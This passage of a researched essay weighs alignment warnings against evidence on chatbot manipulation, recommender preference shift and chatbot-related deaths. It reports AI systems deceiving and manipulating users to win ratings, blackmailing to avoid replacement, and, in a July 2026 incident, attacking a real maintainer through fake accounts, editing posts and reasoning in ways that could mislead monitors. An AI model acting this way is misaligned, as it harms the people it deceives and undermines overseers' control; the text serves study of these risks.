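That is evidence against a strong version of Russell's claim, in which the ranking keeps pushing people towards extremes and the push stops when the ranking is removed. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the effect builds up gradually, because most participants had used these platforms for years, and three months without the ranking might not undo what it had already done. Meta had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which may have made its ordinary feed milder than usual. The experiments measured political attitudes, but a feed could also make people more predictable by narrowing their taste in music or giving them an obsession with house renovation.

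The theory also predicts different effects for different feeds. If Meta's ranking mostly predicted people's immediate reactions to single posts, it would have had little tendency to choose three dull steps that led to seven good ones. So a null result for one company's ranking in 2020 can't rule out the effect in a system trained on whether users come back next month.

### Training chatbots on users' approval

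*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a chatbot learns directly from its users' ratings. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that mostly behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

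| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Support for the temptation | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | Say the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Replies that came after they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
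| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the conversations about temptation, it appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on it, and kept giving the other 98% sound advice. (In a further test, the effect did not depend on descriptions that called users gullible.) Encouraging everyone would have lowered its ratings from the majority, so it scored highest by treating people differently.

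This answers the point about the grandmother. Most users kept getting good advice, so the chatbot could still give it, but training on ratings had changed when it did.

The problem is also hard to detect, because after this training the chatbot often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved its test scores more than its behaviour. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying and learned subtler manipulation, such as asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

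But most of this isn't preference shift. The tempted users already wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to find them and supply it. Only the users who were unsure about trying something harmful resemble the woman with the gardening videos, since the chatbot influenced what they did and got better ratings afterwards. The researchers call that setup unrealistic. They also trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant extra harm, apparently because the training was unstable. Methods for training models on long tasks have improved a lot since 2024, so that result may be weak evidence about current systems.

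### What Claude's users handed over

Anthropic has since looked for related problems in real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead a user to believe something false, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

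| | How it might happen | Signs that it did happen |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms that a user's relatives are conspiring against them | 0.048% of conversations |
| Borrowed value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner toxic, and the user accepts the verdict | None found |
| Actions against one's values | Claude scripts messages to a partner, and the user sends them unchanged | 0.018% of conversations |

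Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations a day. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Borrowed value judgements are the closest of these to preference shift. Users nearly always asked for the judgement themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disagreed with the answer. The severity of this problem usually stayed the same during a conversation, while the potential for false beliefs tended to grow.

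The lack of detected cases isn't very reassuring, because the method could detect a case only if the user expressed regret to Claude in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret. The classifier was also fairly rough. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three problems. When there were signs that a user had actually come to believe something false, ratings were still above average. They were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs,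 often because those users said they regretted it. (Unlike the December sample, the rated conversations did include some detected cases of borrowed value judgements.)

So user ratings can warn a company about harm the user has noticed, but they tend to favour harm the user hasn't noticed. A company that trained on these ratings alone would reward some of the behaviour Williams and colleagues simulated. Anthropic's own reward model did somewhat better, though it didn't reduce the problem. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers and had the reward model choose the best of up to 32 replies to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked without it.

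A test of preference shift needs to follow the same people over time, and none of these data do. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues did, and it found that warm chatbots left people keener on AI companionship than cold ones did, which counts as a preference shift. The shift was small, though, and the difference may come partly from cold chatbots putting people off. The researchers also chose the level of warmth, so the trial doesn't show that a training process would produce that level.

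### Telling preference shift from learning

A change in someone's preferences can also be good. Suppose the woman's feed had shown her jazz instead of politics, and she found it dull for three evenings and then loved it for the rest of her life. Many people would call this an education, even though the click rates could be the same as before. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story about the same numbers in their own examples can make the influence look good instead of bad. No formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish good influence from bad.

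A commenter under Wei Dai's warning noted that an image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with people about what a picture shows, and asked what a person's values could be wrong about if those values are the standard. Wei Dai had no formal answer. He thought that values probably make sense only in a small range of situations and behave almost randomly outside it, and that it would be a mistake to treat the random behavior as what someone really wants.

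One approach is to decide which version of the person should judge the change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for doing this and find problems with all of them. In one of their examples, Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would be glad afterwards that he had. His first conspiracy video scores −100, and each later one scores +100. In another, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one.

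| Whose preferences count | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays off from the third video onwards |
| The person's at the end | Any manipulation is fine if the final Bob approves |
| The person's at the start | Derek becomes a poet and stays miserable, and nobody may change their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone to grow beyond that |
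| Every version's, each of which must prefer the AI to no AI | There may be nothing left for the AI to do |

The comparison with life without the AI is the easiest to measure. In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues used a feed of random items to represent having no recommender. They trained a model on past clicks to predict, before a new feed was released, how it would change users. A feed trained for long-term engagement drew users' preferences towards a single point, and one trained for immediate engagement did so to a lesser degree. Penalising the difference from the random feed reduced the shift while still earning clicks. But the penalty would also discourage changes that people may welcome, such as learning to love jazz.

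Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest examining the system instead of the user. They would compare a feed's recommendations with those it would make if it had been trained the same way in a world where content has no effect on what people want. If the recommendations differ, the feed is exploiting its influence over users' preferences. A piano teacher also fails this test, since she assigns scales because they will change the pupil. She differs from the feed in that her pupil asked for the change and she isn't paid for clicks.

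In practice, calling a change harmful probably requires three facts together: the person would have objected beforehand, the change came about without informing them, and it raised the system's score. The case of the woman with the political videos plausibly meets all three. Many real cases will meet only one or two, such as that of the man who sends an AI-written apology and is later glad he did.

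Guarding against such changes too strictly can also shut out good arguments. Wei Dai noted that someone who feels sure of their values can have an AI block every message that might change those values. Someone who hopes to become wiser can't do that, because they need to hear good arguments and have no reliable way to keep out the bad ones.

### Scoring the warnings

| | Literal wireheading: Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Preference shift: Wei Dai | Preference shift: Russell |
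|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partly held up: training on approval does produce behaviour that exploits the measure, but through words | Open: people's wants can shift, but nobody has shown their values breaking down as he described | Partly held up: long-sighted learners shift simulated users, but no one has caught a real feed doing it |
| Form | Open: both wrote about machines far beyond today's | Partly held up: some people hand moral judgements to a chatbot, but lasting changes in their values are unproven | Open: the 2020 experiments count against rapid political polarisation, not against slower changes in taste |
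| Scale | Open: nothing comparable has happened | No number given | Open: nobody has published a measurement |
| Timing | No date given | No date given | Open: he thought it was already happening in 2019 |

Russell's claim is the easiest of these to settle because platforms already have the data. They know how accurately they can predict each user's clicks, and many keep a small random group of users on an older or simpler version of their feed. If Russell is right, users of the full system should become easier to predict over the years than this comparison group, even when the same model predicts both groups' clicks.

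## Manipulation by an AI in pursuit of its own goal

The alignment community's best-known warning about manipulation is about an AI that has a goal, works out that people could help or hinder it, and manipulates them accordingly. This is more deliberate than the influence of a newsfeed, which can change what people want while aiming only for more clicks. Until July 2026, the case for this warning rested on arguments and staged tests. That month, a model used fake accounts to pressure a real person into approving malicious code, though it did so to finish a task that people had set it.

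### Why almost any goal might lead to manipulation

An agent with almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, becomes more capable, and gains technology and resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) credits the idea to Bostrom and, before him, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Influence over people is useful too, because people control most of the money, computers and off switches. Carlsmith suggests that an AI could get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or blackmail, and could gain wider influence by steering political debate or spreading mistrust.

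A simple calculation shows why the content of the goal hardly matters. Suppose an AI needs a reviewer's approval, and has a 40% chance of getting it honestly and a 70% chance if it pressures the reviewer. Let *V* be how much the AI values success, *c* the chance that someone catches it, and *L* what it loses if caught. Pressure pays when

(0.7 − 0.4)*V* > *cL*

If getting caught is as bad for the AI as success is good, pressure is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 30%. This holds whether *V* is the value of a malaria cure or of a warehouse full of paperclips. A more capable AI would probably persuade more often and get caught less often, and both make manipulation more attractive. Alignment training is meant to add another deterrent, the AI's own unwillingness to manipulate, that is strong enough to outweigh the gain.

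The argument applies only to systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Carlsmith treats it as a claim about how such systems will probably behave, which could turn out to be false. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might wrongly favour one town without considering a plan to deceive the engineers. Developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice, so training might produce AI that doesn't look for such plans. Carlsmith has doubts about this, because the AI would have to keep ignoring useful plans that it was able to recognise.

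Some critics point out that most humans don't seek much power. Carlsmith replies that few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, people hold back partly because power is hard to get, and a very capable AI might find it easy to get. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to over 10% a year later.

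The second half of *What failure looks like* explains how training might produce such a system by accident. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence has a good reason to perform well, since that is how it gets more. Its scores may therefore look the same as those of an AI that just does its job. Christiano used "influence" to mean power in general, and a commenter complained that *Vox* had taken it to mean skill at swaying people. He expected influence-seeking systems to start by being useful and looking harmless, as a safe system would, which makes the early stages hard to test.

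### Planning, reward and imitation

Suppose a user says goodnight to a companion chatbot and it answers that it will be lonely without her. The reply could have at least three causes.

| Cause | Why the chatbot writes it | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | It has a goal that she would serve by staying | It tries something else if the plea fails, and stops once her staying no longer helps |
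| Reward | Similar replies earned higher scores in training | It writes them even when they achieve nothing, and less often after developers change the reward |
| Imitation | Lonely characters in its training text say such things | It depends on the role, and stops when someone changes the scene |

A user may stay up too late whether the chatbot's message comes from planning, reward or imitation. But the danger from planning grows fastest as AI becomes more capable, because a capable planner can find a new tactic when developers block the old one. The causes can also combine, as when a chatbot copies a plea from fiction and training then strengthens the habit because it kept users talking. The classic warning is about planning, so a manipulative message supports it only if planning explains the message better than reward or imitation does.

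### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. It insisted to one user that the year was 2022, suggested that his phone had a virus, and told him he had "not been a good user". It told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. It also threatened users, including security researchers who had probed it.

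Some of this was plainly an attempt at emotional manipulation, and imitation explains it best. A long, emotional exchange starts to resemble a quarrel or a romance, and a language model is good at continuing both. Planning explains it badly, because Sydney had nothing to gain from ending a marriage or winning an argument about the date, and the publicity led Microsoft to restrict long conversations within days. Reward doesn't explain it well either, since few raters would prefer a chatbot that insulted them, though Microsoft has not published enough about the training to rule it out.

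Web search may also have been a more mundane source of Sydney's grudges. When a researcher Sydney had quarrelled with came back, it could find reports of the quarrel online and resume it.

### Chatbots that asked users to save them

Barnes had imagined companies using companion chatbots to plead against regulation. Kokotajlo replied in 2021 that chatbots might do this without companies asking them to. He thought that once people were talking about chatbots that feared being shut down, chatbots would sometimes repeat the idea, and what happened next would depend on what training rewarded. He asked GPT-3 about such regulation five times. Two of its answers were in favor, two were against and one was confused.

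Chatbots did later plead for themselves. In March 2025 the writer Tyler Alterman described a ChatGPT persona called Nova, which had convinced someone he knew that it was conscious and needed help to survive. When Alterman challenged it, it dropped the role. That September Adele Lopez collected many similar cases, most involving GPT-4o, in a LessWrong post, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Some personas had their users start online communities, campaign for AI rights, or post prompts that could produce a similar persona in other people's chats.

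This could happen without a strategy for survival, although it looks like one. Imagine a thousand personas, ten of which happen to ask their users to post such a prompt. A few months later, the descendants of those ten may be widespread on Reddit, while most of the others have disappeared along with their conversations. A cold virus also spreads without planning to. Christiano's essay covers this possibility, since his influence-seeking "patterns" include organisms and companies obsessed with growth. This selection effect also means that Lopez, who relied largely on public posts, was bound to find the personas that asked for publicity.

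Nova's quick change of role suggests imitation, because an AI that wanted to save itself would have had little reason to drop a story that was working. Reward during training may also have contributed, since GPT-4o tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Kokotajlo was right that companies wouldn't need to prompt the pleas, but users often prompted them, for example by asking a chatbot whether it was secretly conscious.

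### Blackmail in a staged test

Planning was much easier to see in tests that Anthropic published in 2025. Its researchers put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. A model would learn from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the replacement. In their written reasoning, they often described blackmail as a way to avoid being replaced, and they seldom tried it when nothing threatened them or their assigned goal.

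The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. The models may also have treated the secret affair as a plot device, since a secret revealed early in a story usually matters later. But one of Anthropic's models used blackmail far more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real than when it wrote that it was probably in a test, which counts against the idea that it was only playing along with a story.

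### The software maintainer

The strongest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the people who ran the project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run harmful code. The maintainer refused the submission, and AISI found no resulting harm.

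AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic regarded the behaviour as severe.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. It had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to complete by permitted means. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

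Mythos 5 used manipulation as a means to an end, much as the classic argument describes. The maintainer's approval was useful to it only as a step towards its target, and it changed tactics when it met resistance. But people had chosen that target. AISI calls the deception a by-product of pursuing the task and reports no sign that the model was trying to gain power for later use.

### Did the model know the maintainer was real?

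Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) followed up with a study of how alignment failures had contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the moment just before the model submitted its code. They took the summary it was using to track its work, inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue in a simulation.

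After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reveal the real cause.

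Such reasoning could also mislead a model's overseers. If a monitoring system reads that a target is only simulated, it may fail to block the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues report that this would probably have happened in a separate incident at Anthropic.

### How common the behaviour is

The same team put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

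| Model | Company | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These are rates of attack, not of manipulation, since a model could sometimes deliver code without manipulating anybody. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have believed that nobody could get hurt. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping and might go further if an attack were easier.

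Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The improvement could therefore reflect better alignment, better detection of tests, or both. Carlsmith anticipated this problem in 2021, when he warned that penalising an AI for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies people would detect, and that more capable systems would give fewer warning signs whether or not they were safer.

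Some evidence points the other way. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. An AI with a settled aim of escaping human control would have had a motive to sabotage that research. These were not the models in the hacking exercises, though, so the result is weak evidence about Mythos 5.

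### MIRI's argument from delusions

The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked when he gave his early warnings, is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In August 2025, MIRI drew a lesson about AI goals from the delusional spirals described earlier. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online material for a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, compares chatbots to a man called John. John agrees that it is wrong to tell someone on the edge of psychosis that they are a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe, but he tells his vulnerable friends exactly that. The piece argues that nobody should give John a great deal of power, even if his friends would have fallen ill anyway.

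MIRI argues that ChatGPT kept behaving like John for months while OpenAI tried to stop it, so training had produced something OpenAI did not intend. MIRI expects the same of far more capable systems, with much worse results.

A chatbot can feed a delusion without having a goal. Training on ratings can explain the flattery, and a long conversation full of grand claims can lead a language model to continue in the same style. Allan Brooks, who had come to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, stopped believing it partly because he asked a second chatbot, which quickly recognised the claims as baseless. Reporters then tested whether the second chatbot could be drawn into a similar conversation, and it could. A chatbot with a stable goal of encouraging delusions would probably not have helped Brooks out of his.

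MIRI accepts that chatbots don't encourage delusions strategically. If ChatGPT's goal were to get as much delusional praise as possible, it could persuade a devoted hedge fund manager to pay vulnerable people to talk to it, and nobody has seen it do anything like that. MIRI and sceptics disagree about what the failure implies. A sceptic can call it a fault in the reward that companies can fix, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests. But MIRI predicted that companies would suppress this symptom and that other odd behaviour would follow. Delusions are therefore a poor test of its theory, which is compatible with the problem getting better or staying the same.

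The hacking experiments are better evidence for MIRI's narrower point, that an AI can know what is right without acting on it. Like John, Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked and then did the opposite. So did most of the other models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested in the same way. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

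### Did the warnings help to cause the behaviour?

The alignment community has written online for more than twenty years about AI that lies, schemes and resists being switched off. Companies train their models on text from the web, so models may have learned some of this behaviour from the warnings.

Experimental evidence supports this. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated which training passages had most affected particular answers. When a large model answered that it would rather not be shut down, the influential passages included science fiction about AI with a desire to survive. In 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues trained small models on varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra text about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra text about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but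 didn't remove them.

The objection fits some cases better than others. Personas that beg for their lives are acting out a familiar scene, but novelists and film-makers wrote that scene long before LessWrong existed, so removing the forum's posts from the training data might change little. The objection fits Sydney less well. In the LessWrong discussion about whether AI misbehaviour comes from stories, one commenter pointed out that tales of AI takeover don't usually feature a jealous chatbot with an inferiority complex about Google Search. The person who had blamed the forum's writing provisionally agreed that it probably wasn't responsible for Sydney.

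It explains even less about the differences between the models AISI tested. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from the same company and presumably learned from much of the same web text, but one attacked in 60% of runs and the other in 0.3%. Most of that gap must come from something else, such as later training or a greater suspicion of being tested.

If alignment writing did contribute to the behaviour, the forecasters deserve less credit for their account of its cause. The behaviour would be just as dangerous, because a maintainer facing a crowd of fake accounts has the same problem whether the AI worked out the tactic itself or picked it up from a story.

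### Scoring the warnings

| | Bostrom and Carlsmith: manipulation as a means | Christiano: influence-seeking from training | Kokotajlo: chatbots that plead for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Partly held up: Mythos 5 deceived people as a step towards a goal, but people had set the goal | Open: no one has shown that training produced an AI that seeks influence in general | Partly held up: companies didn't have to ask for the pleas, but the role of reward is unclear |
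| Form | Partly held up: fake identities and pressure on a real person, but no attempt to keep power | Open: he expected early systems to look helpful, as safe ones would | Held up for pleas to survive; open for campaigns against regulation |
| Scale | Open: both were concerned with the fate of humanity, and this attempt failed | Open: he described a loss of control over society | No number given |
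| Timing | Open: Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, and Bostrom gave no date | No date given | Held up: his 2021 story had such chatbots by 2026, and they appeared by 2025 |

Researchers could test whether a model has a goal beyond its task by letting it reach its target early, while it still controls the fake accounts. If it stops using them, it was probably manipulating people only to finish the task. If it keeps winning the maintainer's trust even though this no longer helps with the task, that would be much stronger evidence for the kind of AI that Bostrom and Christiano had in mind.

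## Harm to people in crisis, and warnings from other fields

Most lawsuits over chatbots are about a chatbot that allegedly failed to help people who were suicidal, delusional, violent or very young, or made things worse for them, rather than about an AI with a goal of its own.

| Who | What the family or state alleges | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian man in his thirties, death reported March 2023 | A companion on the app Chai encouraged his suicide | Known from his widow's account to the press |
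| Sewell Setzer III, 14, died February 2024 | A Character.AI companion drew him into a romance and encouraged his suicide | Settled in January 2026 |
| Adam Raine, 16, died April 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged and assisted his suicide | Part of a joint proceeding in San Francisco |
| Suzanne Adams, 83, killed by her son in August 2025 | ChatGPT confirmed her son's paranoid delusions about her | One suit in the San Francisco proceeding, another in federal court |
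| Man killed at Florida State University, April 2025 | ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT persuaded him that he was bound to suffer, which led to his suicide | Filed in October 2026 |
| Nine American states | OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT is | Filed in June and October 2026 |

None of these cases has yet produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death.

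### The first deaths

The Belgian man had become desperately anxious about climate change and spent six weeks discussing it with a chatbot called Eliza on the Chai app. His widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that he would still be alive without those conversations. The public evidence is her account and the messages she shared with journalists, so outsiders can't judge how ill he was before they began.

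Setzer had fallen in love with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”* recounts that in their last exchange he offered to come "home" to it, as it had asked him to earlier, and it urged him to. That message didn't mention death, and the danger was clear only from what he had written before, so a filter that checked the message alone might have found nothing wrong.

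His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this so early in the case and let most of the claims proceed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. According to Fortune (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and that it helped him hide the signs of an earlier attempt. He mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

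That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because chatbots write long replies and a message recommending a crisis line also mentions suicide. It is more telling that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm and the conversations still continued.

The parents also argue that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material and could have blocked these conversations too (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). But cutting off a suicidal person could leave them with nobody to talk to. A company could instead have its chatbot refuse the dangerous request but keep talking, and alert a parent or a trained person.

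OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, described by Claims Journal (2025), it wrote that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. It also objected that the parents had quoted selectively. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family has since chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

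Both sides' main facts could be true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give a harmful answer, and someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts can be pushed closer to suicide. California law requires only that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not the only cause. But it is hard to show what a person would have done without the chatbot, even with every message available.

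### The cases that followed

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits, four of them over suicides. According to Fortune, their central claim is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. One plaintiff is Allan Brooks, whose mathematical delusion is described above. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court joined twelve cases in February 2026. By August the judge had only just approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

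The killing of Suzanne Adams raises a different problem because she wasn't the user, so she couldn't have heeded an on-screen warning or closed the app. Her estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT intensified the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, and helped direct them at her (Fortune, December 2025). Soelberg also killed himself, and his estate is suing OpenAI too (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 a federal judge allowed his estate's case to continue.

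In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. How much it could have known depends on what it monitors. OpenAI already sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who may contact the police about an imminent threat. In August 2025 it said that, to protect users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

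Mathias Habib's case is unusual because his family says he had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that ChatGPT led him unprompted into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). That count doesn't show who introduced the ideas or how he took them, and many teenagers read bleak philosophy without coming to harm. But if the family is right, a safeguard that looks for signs of crisis might not have detected the danger until very late.

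The eight suits filed on 14 October mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This makes the states' case easier to prove in one respect, because a state can try to show that such claims were misleading without proving what caused any particular death. The states also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and build dependency. That argument looks weaker, since the best-documented episode, the April 2025 update, seems to have been a mistake that OpenAI reversed within days.

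### Why safeguards fail in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In it, the company admitted that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training was meant to prevent.

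Long conversations would be risky even without this degradation. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99.9% of messages from someone in crisis, and each reply is independent of the others. Over *n* messages, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is 0.1% for one message, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. If reliability drops to 99%, the chance reaches 63% after 100 messages. Real replies aren't independent. Once a chatbot has gone along with a dangerous idea, it can build on its earlier answer, which probably makes further failures more likely.

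A RAND study published the same day, which Fortune also reported, found problems even in short tests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally refused to answer the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme ones.

McGill's article describes a longer test, in which researchers posed as delusional users in 12-turn conversations with eight models. Every model sometimes went along with the delusions. In one scenario, the simulated user hinted at a dangerous plan, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wished the user well. The writer repeated that conversation with newer models in April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told him to call a crisis line and asked whom he could contact in the next few minutes, while Gemini 3 in its fast mode still helped with the plan. One person ran this trial once, but it suggests that companies can prevent such failures and that some had done much more than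 others.

OpenAI has since reported large improvements. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared answers to difficult messages about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen to be hard. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of answers, so it is not certain what a good answer is.

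OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later fix for warning signs spread over separate chats. ChatGPT now keeps brief "safety summaries" of serious earlier concerns for a limited time. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. It gives no starting rate, so this could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

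### How many people are at risk

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The company warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. If its detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would add 400,000 people to the total.

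The figure counts people in crisis who use ChatGPT, whether or not it harms them. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide in a year. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, about 720 more or fewer users would die each year, a change that national statistics couldn't detect.

### Evidence that chatbots prevent suicide

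Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the chatbot Replika, and 30 reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The researchers published the results in 2024 but collected the responses before ChatGPT existed.

Thirty people is a striking number for one survey, but the survey had no comparison group. The students had all chosen to keep using Replika for at least a month, so anyone it had harmed badly was less likely to be included. The lawsuits have the opposite bias, because they are about deaths that happened and leave out any that a chatbot may have helped prevent.

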